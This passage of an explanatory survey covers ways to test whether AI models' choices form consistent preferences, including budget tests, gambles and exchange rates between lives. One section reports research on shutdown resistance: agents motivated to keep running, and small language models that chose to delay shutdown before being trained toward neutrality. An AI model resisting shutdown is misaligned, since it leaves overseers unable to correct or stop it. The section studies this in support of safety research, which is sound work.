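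Neither measure can tell an evaluator whether a model has a ranking, as four imaginary models show:

| Model | Average confidence over 20 answers | Probability of an offered label | Are its preferences complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers all options equally good and picks at random | About 59% | 100% | Yes |
| Has no ranking and picks at random | About 59% | 100% | No |
| Has no ranking and picks whichever description comes first in the alphabet | 100% | 100% | No |
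| Has a full ranking but nearly always refuses to answer | Depends on the few answers it gives | Near 0% | Yes |

The alphabetical model would also pass every test for cycles. To detect its missing preferences, an evaluator would have to reword the options or improve one of them.

### Whether a gap is a fault

The economist Robert Aumann doubted that rational people must be able to rank all options, and in 1962 he showed that part of utility theory still holds if they can't. Options can still be assigned numbers so that a preferred option always gets the higher one, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that for some pairs of good options, such as careers in law and as a clarinettist, neither is better and the two are not equally good. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, holds that such options can still be comparable, through a fourth relation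 that she calls being "on a par".

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives an everyday example of this pattern. Someone picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with the chips to mint without. This person does not seem to be making a mistake.

The best-known attempt to find one is a money pump that Chang described in 1997 and that *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses. Someone owns the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers the album for both, then offers the egg back for the album. The owner has no preference against either trade and might accept both, ending up with the egg but not the dollar.

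This money pump is weaker than the one against cycles. An agent with cyclic preferences prefers what it gets in each trade, while the owner's preferences only permit the trades. To argue that the owner is irrational, Gustafsson relies on the premise that only the options still open should affect a choice. Someone who never had the dollar could reasonably swap the album for the egg, so if the past is irrelevant, the owner could too.

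Thornley replies with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the owner refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. The owner gives up nothing preferable by doing so, because the owner does not prefer the egg alone to the album. The candidate with cyclic preferences, however, has to refuse a contract it prefers when it sticks to a plan.

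Thornley also proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent would turn down A for a later choice between B and C only if at least one of them were not worse than A. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out B as worse than A and leaving C, which it likes even less than B. But then C would also be worse than A, so the agent would have kept A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops the idea into a formal rule for choices under uncertainty.

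One objection is that an agent following the policy behaves as if it had filled the gap. After trading for the album, it treats the album as at least as good as the egg and the dollar. This is true within one series of trades, but a different series could lead the same agent to keep the egg. The order of the offers affects what it ends up with, as it does for an agent with a cycle. The difference between gaps and cycles still matters to a recruiter, because a model whose preferences cycle will rank whoever gets the job below a rejected applicant. If the model's preferences only have gaps, following the policy guarantees that it never recommends anyone it ranks below an applicant it has passed over.

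The policy requires remembering earlier trades, so a model that starts every conversation afresh can follow it only if the user keeps a record of them. The same remedy applies to a preference cycle that exists only across conversations.

### Expected utility as a standard for AI

For years, AI safety researchers cited "coherence theorems" to show that a sufficiently advanced system must maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its utilities, or else follow plans that are worse by its own standards. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that none of the theorems they cite shows this. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including completeness. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem also link expected utility to axioms, and none of the three involves losses.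 Dutch book arguments involve losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns plans that do worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley adds that money-pump arguments can't supply the missing justification, because they depend on assumptions about how agents choose, and because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and the remaining axioms presuppose completeness. This criticism doesn't undermine the case against cycles, because an agent with cyclic preferences has a strict preference in every pair of the cycle, so no missing preference can excuse the cycle.

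In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use Thornley's argument as part of a broader case against expected utility as the standard for AI. They argue that a rational agent's preferences need only be extendible, meaning that someone could fill in the gaps without creating a contradiction. For choices without risk, evaluators can test this by keeping only the firm preferences and checking them for cycles. If there are no cycles, at least one complete ranking fits all of those preferences.

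The other objections in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would apply even if rationality required completeness. For many utility functions, finding the best choice takes more computation than any agent could perform. Expected utility theory also predicts little by itself, since some utility function fits almost any behaviour, including doing nothing. And a system that ranks every option may serve undecided people badly, for example by steering someone with no settled preference between careers towards the one it ranks highest.

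These objections count more against making expected utility a design goal than against using it to test particular answers. A company that delegates its investments may want a system that can rank every portfolio, whatever philosophers conclude about whether a career in law can be compared with one as a clarinettist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this, since they favour preferences that are complete within a task and incomplete between tasks.

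### Leaving a gap on purpose

An agent that earns money for its user can usually earn more by running longer, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. Its designers could try to make it indifferent between shutting down early and running longer. But if the agent treats the two as exactly equally good, an extra dollar from either one makes it prefer that option, giving it a reason to resist or seek shutdown. If the agent instead has a preferential gap, meaning that it prefers neither option but doesn't treat them as equally good, it can still lack a preference after the extra dollar is added.

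Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories" of the same length. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers earning $200 in an hour to earning $100 in an hour, but has no preference between running for an hour and running for a day, whatever it would earn in either. Putting raisins in the mint would give the ice cream buyer a preference, but no improvement, however large, should give the agent a preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley argues that, with some further conditions, the agent will then never give anything up to change when it shuts down, even if its other goals are bad.

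To make this trainable, Thornley defines an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. This definition works for an engineer who only wants to predict behaviour. Taken literally, it would be a poor guide to a language model's stated preferences, because a model that picks one option 95 per cent of the time would count as having no preference.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained two small language models to choose at random between short and long trajectories. Each prompt offered a good and a bad trajectory of each length. The reward fell whenever a model kept choosing the same length. Because the model couldn't see its earlier choices, its best strategy was to pick a length at random and then the better trajectory of that length. Before training, Qwen3-8B put 99.5 per cent of its probability on the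 long trajectories. After training, it put 48.7 per cent on them and still avoided the bad options.

In a harder test, the models could delay shutdown, but doing so would somewhat reduce their performance. Their training had not included this kind of choice.

| Model | Average probability of delaying shutdown, before and after | Share of prompts where delaying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
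|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

The training clearly carried over, but incompletely. An agent that never sacrifices performance to delay shutdown would score zero in every "after" column. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when doing so would have improved its performance at every length. Both models are small, and *Towards shutdownable agents* presents the results as early evidence.

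Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent can lose too much by being neutral about how long it runs. Suppose an agent collecting coins can stop after two steps or press a button to continue for three more. A neutral agent presses the button half the time, however many coins it could collect by continuing, so the loss can be arbitrarily large. Thorstad also doubts that anyone has shown shutdown to be difficult enough to justify this loss.

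Cullen and colleagues report that their coin-collecting agents scored 11 to 18 per cent higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones. But they define usefulness as the share of available coins that an agent collects in a run of the length it chose, so the coins it gives up by stopping early don't count. They acknowledge that total coins would better match the ordinary meaning of the word, but reject that measure because an agent that maximised it would prefer to run longer.

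The developers of these agents want them to stop and continue equally often, even when the reward for continuing grows, and would count a firm preference for continuing as a failure. An evaluator who doesn't know how the agents were trained could easily misread an even split. It would look like a tie at first, and then like a failure of completeness once the small-improvement test ruled out a tie.

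## Testing choices over budgets and gambles

A question with two options can show which one a system picks, but not how its choices change when one becomes more expensive. Economists study this by giving someone a budget and a list of prices, recording what the person buys, then repeating the test with different prices. An AI system can take the same test, and it can divide its budget between goods in almost any proportion instead of having to pick one.

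### Two shopping trips

Suppose a system has $10 to spend on apples and loaves of bread.

| Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What the system buys | Cost of the other trip's basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | 2 apples and 4 loaves | $8 |
| $2 | $1 | 4 apples and 2 loaves | $8 |

When apples cost $1, the system bought 2 apples and 4 loaves. It could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves for $8 and spent the remaining $2 on two more apples. If it prefers more food to less, it must prefer 2 apples and 4 loaves to 4 apples and 2 loaves. When loaves cost $1, it bought 4 apples and 2 loaves, and the same reasoning gives the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with the amount of food can fit both purchases.

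The test must assume that the system wants more food, because a system that didn't care about apples or bread could buy anything without contradicting itself. The system also bought more of whichever good was more expensive, which would make sense if it were choosing a present and wanted to look generous. An evaluator can test that explanation by listing the affordable baskets without prices.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to chains of purchases. When the system buys one basket but could have afforded another, it reveals that the purchased basket is at least as good. If a chain of such choices leads from basket x to basket y, then whenever the system bought y, x must have cost at least the whole budget. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to a rule for pairs of purchases that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938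 and Hendrik Houthakker extended to chains in 1950.

### Measuring the inconsistency

GARP either holds or fails, so economists also measure how badly it fails. The most common measure, the critical cost efficiency index, treats a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of the money available. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected basket cost $8 out of $10. When e is above 0.8, the choices still imply that each basket is strictly better than the other. At 0.8, they imply only that each is at least as good as the other, so the system could be indifferent between them. The index is therefore 0.8, which economists often interpret as a waste of up to 20 per cent of the budget.

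The index can also miss a violation entirely. Suppose a system spends $9 on each of two shopping trips. On the first, apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and it buys 1 apple and 4 loaves. On the second, the prices are reversed, and it buys 3 apples and 3 loaves. The second basket would have cost exactly $9 on the first trip, while the first basket would have cost only $6 on the second. The choices violate GARP, but lowering e even slightly below 1 removes the comparison from the first trip, so the index is 1. Andrews shows that random prices avoid this problem if the system spends its whole budget, because exact ties then have zero probability.

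Money-pump indices measure how much money a trader could extract. In the $10 example, a trader could buy 4 apples and 2 loaves for $8 where apples are cheap and sell them to the system for $10 where apples are expensive. Doing the same with the other basket would bring the trader's total profit to $4 on sales of $20, an index of 0.2. The same scheme would lose money against a shopper who bought mostly whatever was cheap. The $9 example has an index of 3/18, or about 0.17, so this measure detects the violation.

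However, a small change in choices can make a money-pump index jump. If the system in the $9 example had bought 2.99 apples and 3.02 loaves on the second trip, that basket would have cost $9.03 at the first trip's prices, just over the budget. There would then be no contradiction, and the index would drop from 0.17 to zero. Andrews sees this as a drawback for training, where a penalty should change gradually as a model's behaviour improves.

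### What a perfect score proves

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that rewards having more explains all of them. The proof also gives a way to check by computer. For each purchase t, with prices pₜ and basket xₜ, the computer looks for a utility number uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra dollar on that occasion. For every pair of purchases, these must satisfy

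uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

In the $10 example, the other trip's basket costs $2 less on each trip, so the conditions are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

GARP is therefore the kind of complete test that Andrews recommends, because purchases that pass it contain no other inconsistency for a further test to find. But many different utility functions usually fit those purchases, and a system would also pass if it spent every budget entirely on weapons.

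A system can also pass by following a rule that has nothing to do with the goods. If it always spends half its money on each of two goods, its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities and it gets a perfect score, even though it may split the money evenly only because that is the easiest way to answer. The evaluator can check for this by replacing one of the goods with something useless and seeing whether the system still splits its money evenly.

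In the best-known early study, from 2023, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, divide budgets in four areas: risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Andrews points out that each budget covered only two goods and that there were relatively few budgets, though enough for the researchers' purposes. With two goods, any violation shows up in a single pair of purchases, so these scores don't show whether the model avoids violations that appear only in longer chains.

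People usually fail the strict test. *GARP-EFM* (2026), by Aguiar and Kashaev, analyses the choices of 154 people who each faced 50 budgets. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average efficiency index was 0.870. These figures don't show that GPT-3.5 was more rational than people, because they come from a different experiment and more budgets create more opportunities for contradiction. A model's high scores also may not carry over to another setting. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model an expert persona, such as an economist, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

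### Moral answers at a price

Budgets can also limit answers to moral questions. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements. One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society. The models answered one round without a budget and then 160 rounds with one. In some of these, for example, the five answers had to add up to 12, with agreement on one of the statements counting double. In others, the scale ran backwards for some statements. The models chose from 100 sets of answers that met the budget.

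Seror compared each model's efficiency index with those of 1,000 simulated models that chose at random from the same lists. Seven models scored higher than at least 95 per cent of their random counterparts, and two of these beat 99 per cent. If all 39 models had been choosing at random, about two would have reached the 95 per cent mark, so the result is some evidence of structure, but not strong evidence that any particular model has moral preferences. The seven included Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, but not GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B.

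The seven models had efficiency indices of only 0.33 to 0.42. Seror warns against reading these literally, since each list was a random selection and may have left out the answers a consistent model would have chosen. For the same reason, failing the test is weak evidence about a model's values. Some models picked "Option 1" every time, and one from Mistral added that its choice was "just a random selection". A list of 100 rows of numbers may be a poor way to ask about ethics.

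Seror also estimated each of the seven models' ideal answers, and nearly all were close to 2.5, the middle of the scale. Llama 3.2 1B had answered 0 to every statement in the free round, but its estimated ideal answers ranged from 2.2 to 2.8. Seror suggests that models under-report their agreement when asked directly. Another explanation is that the lists were spread roughly evenly around the scale, so a model that chose almost at random would also seem to prefer the middle.

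### The independence rule

Gambles allow stricter tests, because expected utility theory restricts how a system may combine probabilities with the value of each outcome. Its central rule is independence, which states that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble leaves their ranking unchanged. For gambles L, M and N and any probability α above zero,

L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N,

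where ≽ means "at least as good as". Anyone who prefers a trip to Rome to a trip to Paris should also prefer a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of Rome to one with a 10 per cent chance of Paris, if both tickets otherwise win the same prize.

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published choices in which many people break this rule. The structure of these choices is easy to see in a version with 100 numbered lottery tickets, one of which is drawn at random.

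| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because an 11 per cent chance hardly differs from a 10 per cent chance and the prize is five times as large. If they maximised expected utility, preferring A to B would mean that

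u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.89 u(1m) + 0.01 u(0),

which simplifies to 0.11 u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0). Preferring D to C gives exactly the opposite inequality. No utility for money, however averse to risk, allows both choices.

### Whether the Allais choices are a mistake

The statistician Leonard Savage defended the rule by comparing what the gambles pay on each ticket. If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D, so those tickets give no reason to prefer one gamble in either pair. On the other 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Savage had at first made the common choices himself, but he decided that one of them was an error.

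The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2013 that the common choices can be rational. On this view, an agent's goals determine how much it values each outcome, but not how it should weigh a chance of doing very well against a risk of doing badly. Someone may reasonably care about a guaranteed minimum. Savage's ticket-by-ticket comparison leaves this out because the minimum is a feature of the whole gamble, not of any single ticket.

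Buchak represents this attitude with a function r that turns probabilities into weights. A gamble's value is the utility of its worst prize, plus each increase in utility from one prize to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that better prize. Suppose the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², which suits a cautious agent. The value of B is then 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1, or about 0.99.

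| Gamble | Expected utility | Value when r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.020 |

With these utilities, an expected utility maximiser picks B and D. Buchak's cautious agent picks A and D, as many people do.

Critics reply that such agents can pay unnecessarily. Suppose the cautious agent holds A and learns that the winning ticket is one of the first 11. A dealer offers to replace its $1 million with a gamble that pays $5 million unless ticket 1 wins. The agent now values the offer at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and would accept it. But holding A and planning to accept the offer amounts to holding B, which the agent ranked below A. An agent that foresees this would pay a little in advance to stop the dealer from making the offer, even though it could keep A for free by refusing.

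The candidate with cyclic preferences over job contracts had the same problem, and the same defence is available, which is to make a plan and keep to it. The case against Buchak's agent is weaker, though, because it ranks all four gambles consistently before the draw, so a recruiter or investor who needs one recommendation can get one.

The Allais choices have at least two other explanations. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that they obey independence if the description of an outcome includes what the agent would otherwise have received. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is then a different outcome from winning nothing in a lottery that one would probably have lost anyway. Even a small weight on regret can produce the Allais choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites a 1986 analysis by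 Isaac Levi that keeps independence and gives up completeness. On his account, people who choose A and D have no settled ranking of the gambles.

An evaluator who finds the Allais pattern in a model's answers should therefore look for evidence that distinguishes between these explanations. If the cause is a stable attitude to risk, the same function r should predict the model's choices in new gambles. If the cause is regret, the pattern should fade when the rules prevent the model from ever learning which ticket won. If the model has no ranking of the gambles, adding a small sum to the rejected one should often fail to settle the choice. If none of these explanations works, and the model's stated goal is the highest average winnings, its choices include an error.

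### Beliefs and preferences together

A system's purchases can satisfy GARP and still not fit any single set of beliefs. Andrews describes a test that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito developed in 2015, in which a system divides a budget between bets. Suppose one bet pays $1 if it rains and another pays $1 if it stays dry. With $10 and equal prices, the system buys 6 rain bets and 4 dry bets, which suggests it considers rain at least as likely as dry weather. With $26 and dry bets costing twice as much as rain bets, it buys 8 rain bets and 9 dry bets, which suggests it considers dry weather at least twice as likely as rain.

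These purchases pass the test for apples and bread, because the $26 basket was too expensive the first time. But they don't fit expected utility with one set of probabilities if each extra dollar is worth the same as the last or less. They would still make sense for a farmer who needs a fixed sum for repairs in wet weather and has little use for more. Andrews notes that a more permissive version of the test lets the value of money depend on the weather, as it does for the farmer. The evaluator has to choose a version, and under the stricter one, choices that reflect an unusual but sensible need would fail.

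### Choices that nearly everyone calls errors

Decision theorists disagree about the Allais choices, but almost all reject choosing a dominated option, meaning one that is no better than the alternative on any ticket and worse on some. Suppose one gamble pays $110 on tickets 1 to 50 and $10 on the rest, while another pays $100 on tickets 1 to 50 and nothing on the rest. Savage and Buchak would both call it a mistake to choose the $100 gamble. That choice is defensible only if the system doesn't want more money, and its other choices will usually show whether it does.

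The word "dominated" has a looser meaning in finance. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses it for a portfolio with a lower expected return and a higher standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) than another. A lottery ticket is dominated in this sense by the money it costs, but buying one isn't necessarily irrational, because someone who likes risk may prefer a small chance of a fortune. An evaluator should check which definition a study uses before treating a dominated choice as an error.

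### Axiom tests and reasoning

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on four rules: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, a condition about mixing good and bad outcomes. Models that reasoned before answering followed these rules more often than models that answered directly. The researchers conclude that models that answer directly often fail even basic requirements of rationality and shouldn't be used for economic decisions.

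In the independence questions, Tak and colleagues tell the model to maximise its monetary gain. In their example, both options pay $10 with a probability of 33 per cent, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20. Picking the $20 option is a clear error given that goal, but picking the $30 option doesn't show that the model maximises expected utility, since Buchak's cautious agent would make the same choice. The example tests dominance, so it can't show whether the model would make the Allais choices.

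To test completeness, Tak and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and counted a violation if the model's choice changed, so a model that tends to pick the first option scores lower.

Reasoning also changed how the models handled risk. When Qwen3-4B reasoned first, it chose between a gamble and a certain sum almost entirely by average winnings. Without reasoning, many models' choices hardly depended on average winnings. Reasoning may bring out the model's preferences, or the model may recognise a textbook exercise and work out the standard answer. In one case, a Qwen3 model asked to choose between $20 and $30 concluded that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, but then picked the $30.

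Tak and colleagues found that emotional instructions affected models' risk-taking much more than their consistency. Telling models to act afraid or angry only modestly reduced their compliance with the four rules, but models told to feel even mild fear never chose to gamble.

Most of the models also avoided unknown odds. When offered $30 for drawing a red ball, they nearly always chose an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls over one with an unknown mix. That choice alone is consistent with expected utility, because a model may assign a low probability to drawing red from the unknown urn. It conflicts with expected utility only if the model also prefers the known urn when the prize is for drawing black. Andrews notes that weaker standards of rationality permit even that pattern, and that some people consider caution about unknown odds desirable in an AI system.

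### Twelve models choose portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between pairs of investment portfolios without reasoning first. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2 and 18 per cent and a standard deviation between 10 and 55 per cent. They presented every pair in both orders and, for most tests, averaged the results.

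All twelve models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Their preferences also formed very few cycles. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, eleven models ranked the first above the third at least 95.7 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7 per cent of the time. Random choices would score 50 per cent. Haiku's score comes from repeated answers, so random variation in its choices between similar portfolios may explain part of the shortfall.

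These results look much better than those of Tak and colleagues, although none of the twelve models reasoned. The results differ partly because Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of position before testing for cycles, whereas Tak and colleagues counted it as a failure. The comparisons were also easier. In a third of those given to the seven open-weight models, one portfolio was better on both counts.

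All twelve models were averse to risk. Buchanan and Foster measured this by fitting the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a larger β means more aversion to risk. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose each model holds a portfolio with a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. With these estimates, Qwen would swap it for one with a standard deviation of 10 if the safer portfolio returned at least about 7.4 per cent. Ministral would make the swap even for a return of 2 per cent, the lowest in the study.

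A cautious investor can be perfectly consistent, so this caution is not an error. But a risk attitude should stay roughly the same when only the wording changes, and some of these did not. When the prompt presented the same portfolios in a compact layout, the risk-aversion estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost indifference to risk, and Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Gemma 4 31B's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings, so the case for calling its caution a preference is much stronger.

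The models strongly tended to break ties by position. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models almost always chose the same label. Among the open-weight models, position decided none of the comparisons in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14 per cent of those that traded return against risk, and 42 per cent of those between portfolios designed to be about equally good. Asking four small models to reason aloud didn't reliably help. Three favoured the first option more strongly, and the fourth switched to favouring the second.

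The models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a different rule from the independence rule for gambles. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals in return and risk, then checked whether the odds of choosing one original over the other had changed. A score of 1 means no change. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest at 0.92. Gemma 4 scored lowest at 0.12, which corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds.

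This ranking is partly misleading, because the score depends on how decisive a model is. Llama 3.1 8B responded least to differences between portfolios and Gemma 4 responded most. A model that gave every option the same probability would score a perfect 1. The score also penalises changes in the strength of a preference that don't change which option is preferred. For someone taking investment advice, it matters more whether the useless third option changes the recommendation. Such a change is an error if seeing that option gave the model no new information.

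Finally, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have specific attitudes to risk, each set by a target value of β. With a target of 0.0001, the β estimated for the trained model on new portfolios was 0.00009, and with a target of 0.0045 it was 0.0046. The training also penalised sensitivity to position, and both versions treated identical portfolios almost equally. A company could therefore train a model to be more consistent and as cautious as its clients need.

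## Measuring and judging extreme trade-offs

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from thousands of one-letter answers that GPT-4o would give up ten American lives for one Japanese life. No single answer contains this rate, so anyone who wants to judge it needs to know how the calculation works and where it could go wrong.

### From letters to utilities

The main experiment in *Utility Engineering* covered 23 models and 500 outcomes. These outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the researchers used 8,965 of them to fit each model's utilities. An algorithm chose the pairs in rounds, favouring outcomes it had rarely compared and pairs whose estimated values were close. The researchers then fitted Thurstone's random utility model and checked its predictions on randomly chosen pairs left out of the fitting.

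The fitted scores predicted the preferred option in 92.0 per cent of the new pairs for GPT-4o and 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. The paper gives cycle rates as logarithms, which convert to about 2.5 per cent of triads for GPT-4o and 33 per cent for the random model. Pure coin-flipping should give 25 per cent, and the paper's treatment of tied answers may explain the difference. The text also reports a rate below 1 per cent for the largest models, which is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o figure.

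It is easy to score better than a random model. A model that sorted the 500 outcomes into five equal groups, from very bad to very good, and guessed whenever two outcomes fell in the same group would agree with its own best-fitting ranking on about 90 per cent of pairs. Only about 1 per cent of its triads would be cyclic. GPT-4o's scores are therefore good evidence that it can distinguish between very different outcomes, such as an asteroid impact and a kayak, but much weaker evidence that it has the finely graded values needed for an exchange rate between nationalities.

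### How a curve becomes an exchange rate

To measure exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good, such as the number of people from a country who are saved from a terminal illness. For each good they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity, a is how strongly the model responds to quantity, and b is the value of a single unit. They dropped goods that the curve fitted badly.

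Suppose Japanese and American lives have the same slope a. One Japanese life is worth as much as N American lives when b(Japan) = a ln(N) + b(US), which gives

N = e^(gap ÷ a),

where the gap is b(Japan) − b(US). The rate depends on the gap divided by the slope, so a small slope can turn a modest gap into an enormous rate.

| Slope a | Extra utility from saving ten times as many people | Rate when the gap is 0.23 |
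|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 100 to 1 |

The value of a single life from each country is the same in every row, and only the response to numbers changes. A rate of ten to one means that switching the nationality affects the model's answers as much as multiplying the number of people by ten. This could be because nationality has a large effect on the answers or because the number of people has a very small one.

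When the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the quantity traded. With a slope of 0.12 for Japanese lives, 0.1 for American lives and a gap of 0.23, one Japanese life trades for 10 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives trade for about 2,500 American lives, or 25 per Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one figure for each pair of goods.

By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in Nigeria, Pakistan and India most and lives in the United States least. It would also trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

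The researchers checked whether the utilities stayed stable when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels or put pages of software logs before the question, and they found high correlations. But the utilities in these checks ran from about −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.23 is less than 4 per cent of the range. With a slope of 0.1, such a shift could change an exchange rate from 10:1 to 1:1 and hardly affect the correlation, so a check on exchange rates has to compare the rates themselves.

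### Choosing lives or choosing news

Critics of the paper questioned whether GPT-4o was choosing between lives. The prompt doesn't say that saving one group means losing the other, so a model could read the options as two pieces of news.

News about a rescue also carries information about the danger. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so news that someone there has recovered from it is simply good news. The same news from Ohio may mean there is an outbreak there. A person could therefore prefer the Nigerian news and still value both lives equally.

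One critic reran the experiment, this time stating in each option both who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions, although the rates still weren't exactly equal.

The paper's lead author replied that the prompt was meant to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline. He added that people die of terminal illnesses everywhere, so the news reveals little about a country, and that the rates had barely changed when the prompt said the people "would otherwise die". This answers the malaria example fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the rates moved towards equality when the prompt also mentioned the people who would not be saved. Either the two versions describe the same choice, in which case the model's rate depends on the wording and neither figure is definitive, or they describe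 different choices, in which case the original question wasn't about whom to save. Either way, the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life is too strong.

The finding about the model's own wellbeing has a similar weakness. When the critic asked GPT-4o mini about extra years of healthy life, it valued them more for "you" than for "you" described as an AI assistant. Some of the apparent selfishness may come from the model not interpreting "you" as an AI.

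Another critic pointed out that readers will take the ten-to-one rate as a prediction of what GPT-4o would recommend in a war or how it would compare charities, but the experiment tested neither. The prediction about charities is more plausible than the one about war, because Slama and colleagues found that models' advice on donations closely follows their stated preferences. A prediction about which outcomes the model would work towards is less plausible, because models' stated preferences had little effect on the quality of their writing.

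The lead author also reported that the rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering, and compared the two sets of answers to fast and slow thinking in people. The conference version of the paper doesn't include these results. If the results hold up, the extreme rates reflect snap judgements, which still matter when a company uses a model without reasoning to save time or money.

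A replication in late 2025 asked newer models the same kind of question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person about an eighth as much as saving a black person. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally, but valued white people about a twentieth as much as the others. Grok 4 Fast valued all groups almost equally. Extreme rates therefore occur in some models besides GPT-4o, but not in all models.

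In the replication, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other category of immigrant or citizen, and "illegal aliens" near the bottom. The two phrases describe largely the same people, so how the model values those people's lives can't explain both rankings. The model was responding at least partly to the tone of the labels, which could also affect the rates for race and nationality. Evaluators can check for this by describing each group in several ways before concluding that a rate reflects something the model values as an end.

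### Testing rates for contradictions

Suppose a system would trade 1 X for 10 Y, and 1 Y for 10 Z. If it would also trade 1 X for 100 Z, its rates are consistent, even if valuing X that highly is shocking. If it would trade 1 X for only 2 Z, its rates are inconsistent, whatever X, Y and Z are.

A system with these conflicting rates could swap 100 Z for 10 Y, the 10 Y for 1 X, and the 1 X for 2 Z. It would accept the rate for each swap but end up with 98 fewer Z. The argument assumes only that the system prefers more Z to less, so an evaluator can call the 2 Z rate an error without judging what the goods ought to be worth.

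When checking exchange rates around a loop of trades, each trade should start with the quantity the previous one ended with, because rates can change with quantity. A shopper might swap one loaf for ten eggs but refuse to swap ten loaves for a hundred eggs, having no use for that many. After finding that 1 X trades for 10 Y, the evaluator should ask how many Z the system would want for 10 Y, rather than multiply the rate for a single Y by ten.

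Rates that come from one fitted utility function always pass this test. With equal slopes, the rate between X and Z is

e^((b(X) − b(Z)) ÷ a) = e^((b(X) − b(Y)) ÷ a) × e^((b(Y) − b(Z)) ÷ a),

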